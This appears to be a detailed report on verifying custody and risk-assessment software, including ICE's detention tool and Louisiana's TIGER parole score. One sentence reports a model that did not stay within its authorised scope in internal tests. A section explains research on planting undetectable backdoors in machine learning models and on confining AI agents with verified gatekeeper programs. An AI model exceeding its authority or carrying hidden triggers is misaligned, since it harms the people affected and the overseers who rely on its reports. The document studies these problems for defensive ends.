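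If the two executables match and the assumptions hold, the suspect compiler corresponds to its source. Wheeler proves this formally. He also applied the method to four compilers, including GCC, which is large and used in industry, and a small one that contained deliberate sabotage. A mismatch is less conclusive, because a harmless difference, such as a recorded time, may cause it. A match also does not show that the source is harmless, so somebody still has to read it for malicious code.

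Another option is to use a compiler with a machine-checked proof that its translations preserve a program's meaning. CompCert is the best-known example. Even this is not a complete guarantee, since Böhme reports that researchers found a false assumption in the proof that could lead a compiled program to produce an unexpected result.

Someone who doubts the compiler can also doubt the operating system and the processor. Böhme compares this to the philosophical problem of infinite regress, in which every belief rests on another that also needs support. An agency has to stop checking somewhere, but it can avoid relying on a single product. For example, it could compile the calculator with two unrelated compilers, run both versions on different types of computer, and have a person examine every case where the dates differ. A saboteur would then have to corrupt both systems in the same way.

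### Defining "malicious"

Before anyone can prove that a program has no malicious behaviour, somebody has to define what counts as malicious. Evans gives the example of a program that replaces advertisements on web pages. The same code could be malware, an ad blocker the user installed on purpose, or something the user knowingly accepted in exchange for something else.

A precise definition of a virus can still cover harmless programs. Cohen (1987), in *Computer Viruses*, defined a virus as a program that modifies other programs to include a possibly altered copy of itself. He pointed out that this covers a useful program that asks for permission, compresses other programs to save space, and attaches a copy of itself so that they can still run. It also covers a compiler that compiles a new version of itself.

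Code analysis can show whether a program does something its rules do not allow, but not whether anyone intended it to. Washington's program failed to subtract the days a prisoner had spent in jail. If an employee had left out the subtraction on purpose, the code would have been exactly the same. Investigators might find evidence of intent in emails or records of who changed the code.

The specification for a release-date calculator gives one correct date for each set of facts, so any other date violates it. A proof that the program always returns the correct date therefore rules out a hidden trigger that changes the date, without anyone having to define malice or guess what a saboteur might try.

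However, the proof covers only the behaviour described in the specification. A program could return every date correctly and also send prisoners' records to an outsider, or delete the log of its decisions. The specification should therefore require that the program does nothing except return a date. This is easy to prove if the language has no instructions for using a network or changing files.

Risk scores are more difficult, because nobody knows the correct probability that a particular defendant will reoffend. If the specification says only that the program must return a whole number from 1 to 6, a program that gives a 6 to every client of one defence lawyer meets it. If the score comes from a published points table, the specification can rule this out by requiring the exact total. Without such a table, as with a model that learns from data, the agency would have to list the facts that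 must not affect the score, and a saboteur could exploit any it left out.

Experts can also leave things out. The team that verified seL4 proved that it kept confidential information separate under a stated security policy. Böhme explains that an attack called Spectre later broke this guarantee by measuring small differences in how long the processor took, which the proof had not covered. A list of forbidden behaviours for custody software would probably have gaps too, so it is safer to specify everything the program may do and forbid the rest.

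## What can be verified about learned models and AI agents

Engineers can prove a release-date program correct because the law fixes the right date for every set of facts. A model that learns from past cases is harder to verify, partly because nobody wrote the rule it follows and nobody can say in advance which of its answers are right.

### Weights instead of rules

A neural network, the best-known kind of learned model, consists of many small units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the results, and usually replaces a negative total with zero before passing it on. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs fit the past cases.

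A reader can find the line in a points table that adds 2 points for a violent charge. In a network with 13,000 weights, that charge may pass through hundreds of units, and its effect can depend on every other fact in the file. The source code doesn't show this effect, because it contains the same multiplication and addition whether the network detains everyone or no one.

The specification is a bigger problem. Whether a program meets the requirement "release only people who are safe to release" depends on what happens after its decisions. Two defendants can have identical files, and only one of them may go on to commit an offence. No program that uses only the files can be right about both, so no proof can show that a program meets this requirement. An agency could instead require "release only people whose chance of rearrest is below 10%", but it could only validate estimates of that chance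 against outcomes, and selective labels limit even that.

Proof is still useful for partial requirements, which specify how different defendants' scores must relate to each other but not which score is correct for a defendant.

### A proof that an extra conviction never lowers the score

One such requirement is that removing a prior conviction from a defendant's file must never raise the defendant's score. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, notes that regulators already impose this general property, called monotonicity, on credit scoring and insurance pricing. If *N*(*x*) is the score that a network gives to file *x*, the network is monotonic in convictions if *N*(*x*) ≤ *N*(*x*′) whenever *x*′ is the same file with more convictions.

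Here is a network with two units. It receives *p*, the number of convictions (0 to 10), and *m*, the number of missed court dates (0 to 5):

- unit 1 = max(0, 2*p* + *m*)
- unit 2 = max(0, *p* − 3)
- score = unit 1 − unit 2

One more conviction raises unit 1 by exactly 2, because 2*p* + *m* is never negative, and raises unit 2 by at most 1. This proves that the score rises by at least 1, whatever the defendant's record. A computer could also check all 66 possible files, but the same reasoning works when there are too many files to check.

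Suppose the supplier retrains the network and the last line becomes score = unit 1 − 3 × unit 2. A defendant with three convictions and no missed court dates scores 6 − 0 = 6. With four convictions he scores 8 − 3 = 5, so the extra conviction improves his score. A verification tool would report these two files as a counterexample. Testers who tried only defendants with up to three convictions would find nothing wrong.

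Models trained on real records make this kind of mistake. *Monotonicity for AI ethics and society* (2023) examined predictions of reoffending based on data from Broward County, Florida. One model gave defendants with two misdemeanours a higher risk than defendants with two felonies. *How to address monotonicity for model risk management?* (2023), which used data from the same county, points out that such a model could give people a reason to commit the more serious offence, and argues that nobody should use it. The model probably makes this mistake because few people in the data have some combinations of offences, so it fits chance patterns in their records.

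Monotonicity is a weak requirement, however. A network that gives every defendant the highest score satisfies it. Proving monotonicity also doesn't establish how much a conviction should add to the score, or whether people with a score of 6 reoffend as often as the agency claims.

Verification tools can check some other partial requirements with about the same effort. Wurm includes a version of fairness in which changing one protected fact, such as the defendant's sex, must never change the network's classification. He also considers the stricter requirement that a secret fact have no effect on the output. A trained network that receives the fact will usually fail this requirement, often by a margin too small to matter, so withholding the fact is simpler.

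### How large a network the tools can check

Each unit in the example either passes on its total or outputs zero. Two units therefore have up to four combinations, and 300 units have up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. The best tools avoid checking most of these by calculating the range of values that each unit can take. In the example, unit 1 never has a negative total, so a tool only has to consider whether unit 2's total is above or below zero. When the ranges are too wide to settle the question, the tool splits the problem into smaller cases and calculates the ranges again.

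No known method is fast on every network. Wurm shows that checking monotonicity is "co-NP-complete" for networks of this type. Roughly, this means that anyone can quickly confirm a violation once it has been found, but ruling out all violations may take impractically long. Researchers hold a yearly contest to test how well the tools do on particular networks.

In the latest contest, described by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, the winning tool settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track. It proved that the requirement held in 1,982 of them and found a counterexample in the other 1,182. The networks varied enormously in size, but so did the scope of the proofs:

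| Network | Weights and other learned numbers | What one proof covers |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | A range of values for 30 inputs |
| Aircraft collision warnings | 13,000 | Ranges of values for 5 inputs |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | One picture, with tiny changes to its pixels |
| Large image classifier | 138 million | One picture, with changes to one or more pixels |

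The largest number in the table is misleading on its own, because a proof about the image classifier shows only that certain small changes to one photograph do not alter the answer. A custody agency would want a proof that covers every possible defendant, which is closer to what the tools do with the aircraft networks. Those networks have 300 units each. A risk score based on a dozen facts would not need to be much bigger, so current tools could probably check it.

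Verification tools still fail on some questions about other networks of moderate size. Ladner and colleagues report a test of six image classifiers, with 10,000 questions for each and a limit of 1,000 seconds per question. For one of the six, the winning tool ran out of time on 14% of the questions.

Language models are far beyond this range. They use a design called the transformer and typically have billions of weights. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the designers of the vision transformer test shrank the networks to two or three layers because transformers are so hard to verify.

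The tools also handle some questions better than others. Checking monotonicity involves comparing two runs of the same network, which the contest's standard specification language could not express directly until a new version in 2026. That year's contest included 50 monotonicity questions based on the aircraft networks.

An agency can ask a supplier for a network that is proven to be monotonic. *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks* (2020) presents a way to produce one by making verification part of training. Wurm also mentions designs that are monotonic whatever weights training produces, so they need no separate proof.

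### Mistakes in the verification tools

Eight of the 13 tools in the 2026 contest gave at least one wrong answer or claimed a violation without a valid counterexample. The winner had one such failure, and another tool had 955, mainly because of a last-minute bug in how it reported counterexamples.

Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that violated the requirement on one computer but not on another, because the two rounded intermediate results differently. A proof that assumes exact arithmetic may therefore not hold in a borderline case on the computer that a court uses.

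Vibecheck, the second-placed tool in 2026, was largely written by Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming assistant, working with two researchers over two months. The results list no wrong answers from it, but people may reasonably hesitate to rely on such a tool when somebody's freedom is at stake. The organisers' long-term goal is for every tool to produce a proof that a separate program can check, which would make it less important who or what wrote the tool.

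### Hidden triggers in learned models

A network has a hidden trigger if setting some of its inputs to particular values forces a particular result, whatever the rest of a defendant's file contains. Wurm proves that when the triggers come from a finite list of values, checking for one is harder in the worst case than checking monotonicity, under a standard assumption in the theory of computation. Running an ordinary verification tool a manageable number of times therefore can't always settle whether a trigger exists. Some networks may still be easy to check, and Wurm cites a method by Pham and Sun that combines sampling with analysis to certify that no trigger of a given shape works more often than a stated rate.

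*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, under cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains certain models can plant malicious behaviour that no efficient test can detect, even with full access to the model and its training data.

That result, which applies to inspectors with full access, covers two fairly simple types of model, those that use random Fourier features and networks with a single layer of randomly chosen hidden units. It assumes that no fast method exists for two mathematical problems, one about regular grids of points in many dimensions and the other about a tightly connected group hidden in a random network. For inspectors who can only submit inputs and see outputs, Goldwasser and colleagues proved a similar result about every type of model, assuming that digital signatures are secure. They did not prove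 the full-access result for the large networks that companies train today, but this is not evidence that those networks are safe.

They also considered several remedies that do not require finding the malicious behaviour:

- The supplier could prove that it ran an agreed training method with random numbers from a trusted source. This works if the agency is buying computing power, but not if it relies on the supplier to design the training.
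- The agency could train the model a little more, but some planted behaviour survives this.
- The agency could add random noise to each input. It would need to know how large the saboteur's changes are, and noise makes little sense for a count of convictions.

Later work by Goldwasser and three other researchers, *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024), shows that it is sometimes possible to remove such behaviour without detecting it. Its guarantees apply only when the correct answers roughly follow certain mathematical patterns, such as a weighted sum, and nobody has shown that reoffending follows such a pattern.

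Removing unnecessary inputs also makes wrong scores harder to hide in learned models. In an example from Goldwasser and colleagues, a corrupt supplier tells loan applicants to change the last few digits of the amount they request. A risk score that receives missed court dates only as "none, 1, or 2 or more" has no such digits to change. If the list of inputs is as short as the Public Safety Assessment's, the agency can read the output for all 1,368 possible files, so cryptography cannot hide a wrong score. Wrong scores are much easier to hide when the inputs include exact dates, sums of money or free text.

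### Proofs that depend on a model of the world

Some researchers hope to prove much more than monotonicity. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (David Dalrymple and colleagues, 2024) proposes building AI systems with three additional parts: a mathematical model of how the system's actions affect the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to that model. The guarantee could be probabilistic, such as a chance of harm below one in a million.

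Andrew Dickson objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs are about symbols, not the world. Proving something about a physical event requires accurate measurements of the initial conditions and a model that captures everything relevant. He thinks neither will be available for most of the dangers that people want AI systems to avoid.

Kaulen and colleagues describe a contest problem that requires proving that a neural network controller keeps a small drone stable. To make this manageable, the designers replaced the equations of the drone's motion with a second neural network trained to approximate them. A successful proof therefore shows that the controller can stabilise the approximation. Whether it can stabilise the drone itself depends on how close the approximation is, which only flight data can establish.

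Defenders of the proposal can reply that all engineering relies on models. A bridge designer's calculations, for example, are valuable because they use a good model of steel and wind. Dalrymple and colleagues explicitly define the guarantee relative to the model. A proof also makes its assumptions explicit, so critics can challenge them one by one.

This is a good reply for bridges and perhaps for drones, but a weak one for bail, because the model of the world would have to predict what a defendant does after release, and existing predictions are poor by engineering standards. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of six tools used at the bail stage. When comparing a defendant who went on to fail with one who did not, the tools rated the first as riskier between 64% and 73% of the time, while guessing would achieve 50%. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also report that very few validation studies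 measure whether the predicted probabilities match actual outcomes. A proof that a program is safe according to such a model would be no more reliable than the risk score.

### Language models asked to follow the law

Unlike a points table, a language model can read a police statement or a lawyer's argument. Its answer should not depend on their wording.

Formal proof has made only a small start on this problem. In one contest test that Ladner and colleagues describe, a language model turns a sentence and several rewordings of it into lists of numbers. A tool then tries to prove that a small separate network gives the same classification to every list within a range that includes all of these lists. A successful proof covers the small network but not the language model, and another rewording might produce a list outside the range.

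Researchers have to rely on experiments to assess the language model itself. Jonathan Choi's *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges* (2025) found that models' answers to questions of legal interpretation depended heavily on how he phrased the prompt. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025), Andrew Blair-Stanek and Benjamin Van Durme gave leading models 500 hard questions drawn from real cases, using settings that should have made the answers as repeatable as possible. The models sometimes changed which party they chose as the winner when exactly the same question was repeated.

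These results show that some systems called AI, unlike a fixed formula, do not always treat like cases alike. An agency could store the first answer or fix the software so that identical files get identical results, as the researchers did with the language model they tested on Dane County cases. That would hide the instability without removing it, because a trivial change to the file could still produce a different answer.

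Experiments on whether models follow the law have been more favourable. In *Judge AI* (2025), Eric Posner and Shivam Saran gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated appeal in a war crimes case that other researchers had earlier given to 31 US federal judges. Versions of the case varied in whether they portrayed the defendant sympathetically and whether the lower court's decision followed precedent. Precedent strongly affected the model's decisions, but sympathy did not. The judges showed the opposite pattern. Posner and Saran tried and failed to make the model behave more like the judges by changing the prompt. Their follow-up, *Silicon Formalism* (2026), found that the newer GPT-5 reached the legally correct result more often than federal judges did on a different problem.

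Whether this makes the model a better judge depends on the decision. If a statute fixes a release date, sympathy should not affect it. If the law requires a parole board to consider remorse or family ties, a decision that ignores them may be unlawful. Both experiments also used short invented cases with clear facts, whereas much of the difficulty in a bail hearing is working out what happened.

Experiments like these are still useful to an agency because inconsistency is easy to demonstrate. Testers can change a name, reorder two paragraphs or replace a word, and if the outcome changes, they have found a fault without needing to know the right decision. A long run of unchanged outcomes is weaker evidence of consistency, because testers can try only a small fraction of the possible changes. If each word in a 20-word sentence has one acceptable substitute, the sentence has more than a million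 versions, and a case file contains hundreds of sentences.

### Limiting what an agent can do

An AI agent is a system, usually based on a language model, that takes actions as well as producing text. In a prison, it might search court databases, email a clerk about a missing warrant, and prepare a release order. It can therefore do harm during a task, before anyone sees the result.

In *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026), Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned public release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. If the report is right, testing revealed the problem before release, but a model that passes such tests may still exceed its authority in a situation the testers did not try.

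Nobody can currently prove that a large agent will stay within its instructions, but engineers can restrict what it can do. They can place a small conventional program between the agent and the prison's systems that lets the agent only read three named databases and submit a proposed release date. They can then verify that program with the methods used for ordinary code. The restriction holds however badly the agent behaves, provided it has no other route to those systems.

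This controls which actions the agent takes but doesn't ensure that they are right. The agent might propose a release date for the wrong prisoner when two have the same name, or leave an earlier sentence out of its summary. The small program should therefore look up the prisoner's sentences itself, recalculate the date, and send any disagreement to a member of staff.

### The case for models that people can read

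The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin thinks agencies should avoid most of these problems by not using opaque models for high-stakes decisions. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), she argues against the common practice of using a second, simpler model to explain an opaque one. A simpler model that always matched the original's output could replace it, but one that matches 90% of the time is wrong about the other 10% of cases, and a defendant cannot tell whether his is one of them.

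She gives an alternative that a computer derived from the Florida data. It predicts that a person will be arrested within two years if any of these is true:

- he is a man aged 18 to 20
- the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences
- the person has more than three prior offences

Rudin reports that this rule is about as accurate as COMPAS on those data. The rule is also almost trivial to verify. A reader can see within a minute that an additional offence never changes the prediction from arrest to no arrest. They may also notice that a woman with two prior offences gets a favourable prediction at 20 and an unfavourable one at 21, and that the rule treats young men differently from young women. Both are grounds for objecting to the rule, and a reader can find them without special tools.

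The usual objection to simple models is that they are less accurate, so an agency using one needlessly detains more people or fails to prevent more crimes. Kleinberg and colleagues' New York model, for example, combines many decision trees, each correcting errors made by the earlier ones, and nobody could read it as a single rule. If such a model can keep the same number of people out of jail with less crime, requiring a readable one would lead to more crime or more detention.

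Rudin considers the trade-off largely a myth when the data consist of a modest number of meaningful facts. The evidence that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi review fits her view reasonably well. They report mixed results from studies comparing machine learning with older statistical methods for predicting crime, and suggest that complex models gain most from data such as text, sound and video. Criminal records usually provide only a few facts, such as age, earlier offences and pending charges. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found only one advanced machine-learning system in use, at Pennsylvania's parole board.

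The reply may become stronger as agencies give their models more text. A system that processes the whole police statement might detect that a defendant threatened a particular witness, which no short points table would record. Even then, the agency could have the language model extract that fact, have a person confirm it, and use a readable rule to determine how it affects the decision.

For certain high-stakes decisions, Rudin's proposed policy would forbid an opaque model only where an interpretable one performs equally well. Under this policy, a supplier that wants to sell a prison an opaque risk score would have to show that the score predicts better than the best short rule anyone can build from the same records.

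## Whether the approved rule is the rule in use

The rule in use can differ from the approved one without any sabotage or hidden trigger. An agency can have experts check a program, then change it the following week or start using it for something else. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) twice removed lenient options from the tool that advises its officers on detention. Louisiana began refusing prisoners parole hearings based on a score designed to direct help to them.

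### How ICE's tool lost two of its options

ICE began using its Risk Classification Assessment nationwide in January 2013. Koulish and Evans (2020), in *Injustice and the Disappearance of Discretionary Detention under Trump*, describe how it works. The program first checks whether the law requires detention. It then uses database records and an interview to rate the person low, medium or high for danger to the public, and again for the risk of not turning up to later proceedings (flight risk). From the two ratings it originally produced one of four recommendations:

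- release
- detain, but allow release on bond, a deposit of at least $1,500
- detain without bond
- leave the decision to a supervisor

An officer records whether he agrees, and a supervisor makes the final decision.

ICE can make the tool harsher by changing the points for each fact, the seriousness rating of each offence, the cut-offs between low, medium and high, or the recommendation for each pair of ratings. In February 2015, under President Obama, it removed the bond recommendation and stopped rating recent arrivals as a low flight risk. In June 2017, under President Trump, it removed the recommendation to release. ICE said it did this to bring its processes into line with an executive order on immigration enforcement, according to Government Executive's *Border Agents Hacked Their 'Risk Assessment' System To Recommend Detention* (2018).

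The tool could still refer a case to a supervisor, so that article is not quite right to say that it now always recommended detention. In New York in 2018, the tool rated 163 people low on both risks. It referred 144 of them to a supervisor and recommended detention for the other 19.

### Low-risk people in New York

These figures are public because the New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU) requested ICE's records and then had to sue for them (NYCLU, *Jose L. Velesaca v. Decker et al*). David Hausman, then a doctoral student at Stanford and previously a lawyer for the ACLU, analysed the data for a lawsuit against ICE's New York office (*Declaration of David Hausman*, 2020).

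From January 2013 to June 5, 2017, the tool rated 874 people low on both risks. ICE released 40% of them and offered bond to another 7%. From June 6, 2017 to September 2019, it rated 322 people this way, and ICE released 3% and offered bond to 1%. The combined share fell from 47% to 4%. The share who left custody may be lower, since some people could not have paid the bond.

This comparison makes the fall look more sudden than it was. The table uses the declaration's yearly counts, with 2017 divided by subtraction.

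| Period | Low-risk people | Tool recommended release | ICE released them or offered bond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 151 | 37% | 56% |
| 2014 | 331 | 71% | 65% |
| 2015 | 124 | 64% | 24% |
| 2016 | 113 | 73% | 42% |
| 2017, to June 5 | 155 | 95% | 21% |
| 2017, from June 6 | 89 | 0% | 4% |
| 2018 | 163 | 0% | 3% |
| 2019, to September | 70 | 0% | 4% |

In early 2017 the tool recommended release for nearly all of these people, and ICE detained about four fifths of them anyway. The change in June made the software match what officials were already doing. Koulish and Evans found a similar pattern in the broader group of people rated a low danger to the public. Supervisors overrode the tool in about 15% of these cases in February 2017 and almost 40% in May, and the rate dropped quickly once ICE installed the new version.

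Koulish and Evans say ICE judged the tool by how often staff overrode it, which gave the agency a reason to edit the tool until staff agreed with it. A tool maintained this way will drift towards whatever officials already prefer, so a low override rate is very weak evidence that its recommendations are good.

### ICE's answer, and *Velesaca v. Decker*

When journalists asked about the missing option, ICE replied that its deportation officers always make the final custody decision, the ABA Journal reported. A spokesman also told Vice, for *ICE Modified Its Risk Assessment Software So It Automatically Recommends Detention*, that the tool could still make recommendations on bond. But in New York, it had not recommended bond in any of the 11,185 cases after February 13, 2015.

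In February 2020, NYCLU and the Bronx Defenders, a legal aid organisation, sued on behalf of Jose Velesaca and others whom the New York office had detained. They alleged that the office was refusing release to virtually everyone, without the individual assessment that immigration law requires. Detainees could later ask an immigration judge for bond, but might wait weeks or months for a real chance to do so.

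ICE denied having a "no-release policy", according to Hellerstein (2020) in *Opinion & Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for a Preliminary Injunction*. It said that its officers had considered each person's circumstances, and that 2,108 of the office's 2,477 arrests in the 2019 fiscal year involved someone with a conviction or a pending criminal charge. That might explain a high overall detention rate, but it is a much weaker explanation for detaining people whom ICE's own tool had rated low on both risks.

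In a preliminary ruling on March 31, 2020, before any trial, Judge Alvin Hellerstein ordered the office to return to individual assessments. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Velesaca v. Decker*, he found a "clear and substantial likelihood" that the plaintiffs could show the policy existed, relying on the rise in detention rates. ICE had accepted that such a policy would conflict with immigration law, at least if the agency adopted it without public notice and comment.

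The two sides settled in March 2022, with no admission of wrongdoing. The *Stipulation and Order of Dismissal and Settlement* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2022) required the office to decide each case individually, normally within 48 hours, and to record its main reasons on a worksheet. Every three months, ICE also had to send the plaintiffs' lawyers data on each case, including the tool's scores and recommendation, whether the officer and supervisor agreed, and the final decision.

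However, the settlement let ICE change the tool and required it to tell the lawyers only if a change removed one of the listed data items. ICE could therefore have altered the points for every fact without notifying anyone. The settlement also confirms that in 2022 the tool still could not recommend release or bond. ICE agreed to remind its officers that both remained available and that the tool "is not the final decisionmaker."

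The reminder seems to have made little difference. On August 7, 2025, Hellerstein ruled that the office was breaking the settlement. Newsday reports that from March 2022 to February 2025 the office released people in 0.8% of cases and set bond in 0.4%. The comparable figures before June 2017 were about 16% for release and 13% for bond. The 4% above is not comparable because it covers only low-risk people.

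The judge told ICE to work out a compliance plan with the plaintiffs' lawyers. One of those lawyers told City Limits, a New York news site, that what compliance looks like "isn't clear". The order adds a day of monitoring for every day that ICE fails to comply, according to The Bronx Defenders' *Federal Judge Orders ICE to Follow the Law*. None of these accounts mentions whether ICE had restored the missing recommendations by 2025, so it is uncertain which recommendations the tool can make now.

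### How far officers followed the tool

The New York table can't show how much the software change itself mattered, because detention was already rising. Hausman (2025), in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, tried to isolate its effect with regression discontinuity in time, which looks for a sudden jump in decisions at the date of the change. People ICE arrested just before June 5, 2017 were probably much like those it arrested just after, and a gradual trend would not produce a sudden jump, so a jump on that date is likely to come from the new software. But if ICE had also given its officers new instructions that day, the estimate would wrongly include the effect of those instructions.

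Releases, including releases on bond, fell from around 10% of decisions to around 5%. ICE had also cut the tool's referrals to supervisors by two thirds, so the tool now recommended detention in more than nine cases out of ten. Officers overrode those recommendations only slightly more often than before, and supervisors became more likely to overrule the releases that officers did order. The study could not separate the effects of losing the release option from those of changes to the flight-risk scores.

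Removing the recommendation to release could have such an effect, even though officers had rejected it well over half the time, because they almost never rejected a recommendation to detain. Suppose the tool recommends release for 100 people and officers agree in 40 cases. If it instead recommends detention for the same 100 and officers accept almost every recommendation, nearly all of those 40 people are detained.

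So the officers deferred to the software only when it favoured detention. Judges in bail cases override recommendations in both directions, and Hausman knows of no court where they virtually never override a recommendation to detain. He suggests that ICE officers behave differently because they answer to their superiors. When the software recommended detention, ICE had in practice delegated the decision to it, even though an officer signed each one.

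### TIGER's change of purpose

Louisiana lawmakers openly changed the purpose of a score called TIGER (Targeted Interventions to Greater Enhance Re-entry). ProPublica, working with Verite News, reports that the state's corrections department and researchers at Louisiana State University built it with a $1.75 million federal grant, under a 2014 federal initiative to reduce prison populations. The prisoners most likely to reoffend were supposed to get the most addiction counselling, therapy and job training.

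Officials began using the scores in parole decisions in 2018, as one consideration among several. A law that took effect in August 2024 bars prisoners rated moderate or high risk from parole hearings. ProPublica describes the score as the sole measure of eligibility, but the law also requires a longer clean disciplinary record than before. About 13,000 people, nearly half the state's prisoners, have one of these ratings, though some would not qualify for parole anyway. Seven experts told ProPublica that no other state uses risk scores to rule out so many prisoners automatically.

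Calvin Alexander, the prisoner with a moderate score mentioned earlier, is 70, nearly blind and uses a wheelchair. He was more than halfway through a 20-year sentence for drug offences. He had taken anger management classes, learned a trade, enrolled in drug treatment and kept a clean disciplinary record. Two months before his hearing, the prison told him in writing that he was no longer eligible. Earlier parole violations weigh heavily in the score, and Alexander had broken his parole for a 1994 conviction by drinking and staying out past his curfew.

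Alonzo Allen had the same rating and a similar record, but his hearing was in 2021. His warden praised his work in prison, a board member asked whether the score might be wrong, and the board voted unanimously to release him. Nearly four years later he was working as a truck driver and had not violated his parole. One success does not prove that the score was wrong, but his case shows the kind of evidence the board can no longer hear, such as a warden's praise for a prisoner's work.

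State senator Patrick McMath, who wrote the bill, said that unrealistic applications were crowding out the most deserving prisoners and that he wanted a more efficient system. ProPublica counters that the board heard 40% fewer cases in 2023 than in 2016. That drop doesn't settle whether deserving prisoners were being crowded out, because a board that hears fewer cases may also have a longer queue. Governor Jeff Landry wanted to restrict parole because he saw early release as an insult to victims, and the chair of the parole board said Landry's reforms would improve public safety.

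Paroles fell from 32 a month in 2023 to six a month after the law took effect. The score can't account for the whole drop, because the law also requires a unanimous vote of the board. But the score prevented at least 70 hearings in the first four and a half months.

The law may also be unconstitutional. The US Constitution forbids laws that increase the punishment for a crime after it was committed, and the law professor Sonja Starr argues that tying parole to a score prisoners can't lower appears to do that. ProPublica's article mentions no court ruling on the question and does not cover any later challenge or amendment.

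### Why a good score for one purpose can be wrong for another

TIGER might accurately identify who needs help and still be a poor test for parole. Officials assigning treatment need to know how likely a prisoner is to reoffend without it, while a parole board needs to know how likely he is to reoffend now, after any treatment. TIGER relies mostly on a prisoner's past, such as his work history and age at first arrest, so if a drug programme halves his risk, his score stays the same. The better the programmes work, the more the score exaggerates the risk of those who complete them.

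The cut-off may also be wrong. Suppose officials think prisoners should be offered a course if their chance of reoffending is at least 20%, but refused parole only if it is at least 60%. A prisoner with a 40% chance should then get both the course and parole. If the state uses the 20% cut-off for both decisions, he will be offered the course but refused parole.

### What verification would have caught

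A proof that the software met its current specification would probably have found nothing wrong in either case. ICE had changed the specification along with the program, and Louisiana did not need to change TIGER's formula to change its effect. Different checks would have exposed the two problems:

| Check | ICE's tool after June 2017 | TIGER after August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Does the program match its current specification? | Probably | Probably |
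| Does it still pass the tests for the earlier version? | No, because low-risk people no longer get "release" | Yes, if the formula is the same |
| Do officials still use it for its original purpose? | Officially, yes | No |

A single test of ICE's tool, using a person with low ratings on both risks and no ground for mandatory detention, would have been enough to show that the program no longer recommended release. Each risk has three levels, which gives only nine pairs of ratings, so a member of Congress could have read the whole table of recommendations.

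Validation might have revealed the problem earlier. ICE kept using the tool even after a 2015 report by its parent department, the Department of Homeland Security, called it "not effective in determining which aliens to release", as quoted in the ABA Journal.

For TIGER, the useful evidence would have come from parole records, and testing the software would not have helped. Researchers could have looked at people like Allen, whom the board had released despite moderate scores, and compared their later arrests with what the score predicted. Selective labels would limit the comparison, since the board presumably released the most promising people with moderate scores. Even so, legislators would have learned something about the people they were about to exclude.

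### Approving each version and each use

Programmers routinely use version control, which records every version of a program, what changed in it and who made the change. ICE did at least part of this. Koulish and Evans note that its database recorded which version of the tool had handled each case, and the tool had reached version 6.4 by 2017. The record helped researchers reconstruct the changes years later, but it didn't prevent them, because nobody outside the agency had to approve a new version or even be told about it.

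Reviewers should therefore approve one exact version of the program, including the cut-offs and the table of recommendations, and the approval should lapse if any of these changes. Before approving a replacement, they could run both versions on past cases and count how many results differ. The old version of ICE's tool had recommended release for 599 of the 874 low-risk people in New York, and the new one would have recommended it for none. A reviewer who saw that difference would at least have asked for an explanation. Urgent corrections should not have to wait for approval, since people stay in custody in the meantime. They could take effect provisionally and expire unless reviewers confirm them.

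The approval should also name the use, such as "to decide which prisoners are offered treatment". Using the score as evidence at a parole hearing would then need a new approval, and so would using it to refuse a hearing. The program would be the same each time, but a mistake would do the prisoner more harm. However, an agency's rules can't bind a legislature. Louisiana's lawmakers were entitled to change their minds about parole, and only later lawmakers or a court applying the constitution could undo the change.

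### Proving which rule decided a case

The cryptographic commitments that Kroll and colleagues propose would expose an agency that approved one rule and ran another. The agency would publish a commitment to the approved rule, log every case, and prove that the committed rule produced each result.

Suppose a county gives defendants 1 point for each recent missed court date and 1 point for a pending charge, and releases anyone with 2 points or fewer. On March 1 it adds a long random number to the text of this rule and puts both through a hash function, a public calculation that turns any text into a short string of characters. It publishes the string, which is the commitment. Changing a single character of the rule would produce a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to find another rule that produces the same one. Without the random number, an outsider could guess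 the rule by trying "1 point or fewer", "2 points or fewer" and so on until the strings matched.

The county then logs the facts of each case, the version of the rule and the result. Each entry includes a hash of the entry before it, so deleting or altering an old entry breaks the chain. The county publishes the newest hash every day, which prevents it from rebuilding the whole chain later.

In April, somebody secretly lowers the limit from 2 points to 1. A woman with one missed court date and a pending charge has 2 points, so the program detains her. At her hearing, the judge orders the county to produce the rule and the random number, and recalculates the string from them. The judge will know something is wrong whichever rule the county produces. If it produces the original, the string matches, but under that rule she should be free. If it produces the altered one, the string doesn't match.

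### What a zero-knowledge proof adds

The judge can check this case because she may see the defendant's file, but the public can't check thousands of cases in the same way without reading everyone's records. A zero-knowledge proof solves this problem by showing that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here the statement would be that the committed rule, applied to the facts sealed in this log entry, gives this result.

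Small numbers show how anyone can check a sum without seeing the numbers in it. To seal a number *x*, the county picks a secret random number *r* and publishes the remainder when 2ˣ × 3ʳ is divided by 23. For the woman in the example:

- one missed court date, with *r* = 2: 2 × 9 = 18, so the county publishes 18
- one pending charge, with *r* = 3: 2 × 27 = 54, so it publishes 8

Someone who sees the 18 can't tell how many court dates she missed, because 18 could also come from no missed dates and *r* = 9, or from two missed dates and *r* = 6.

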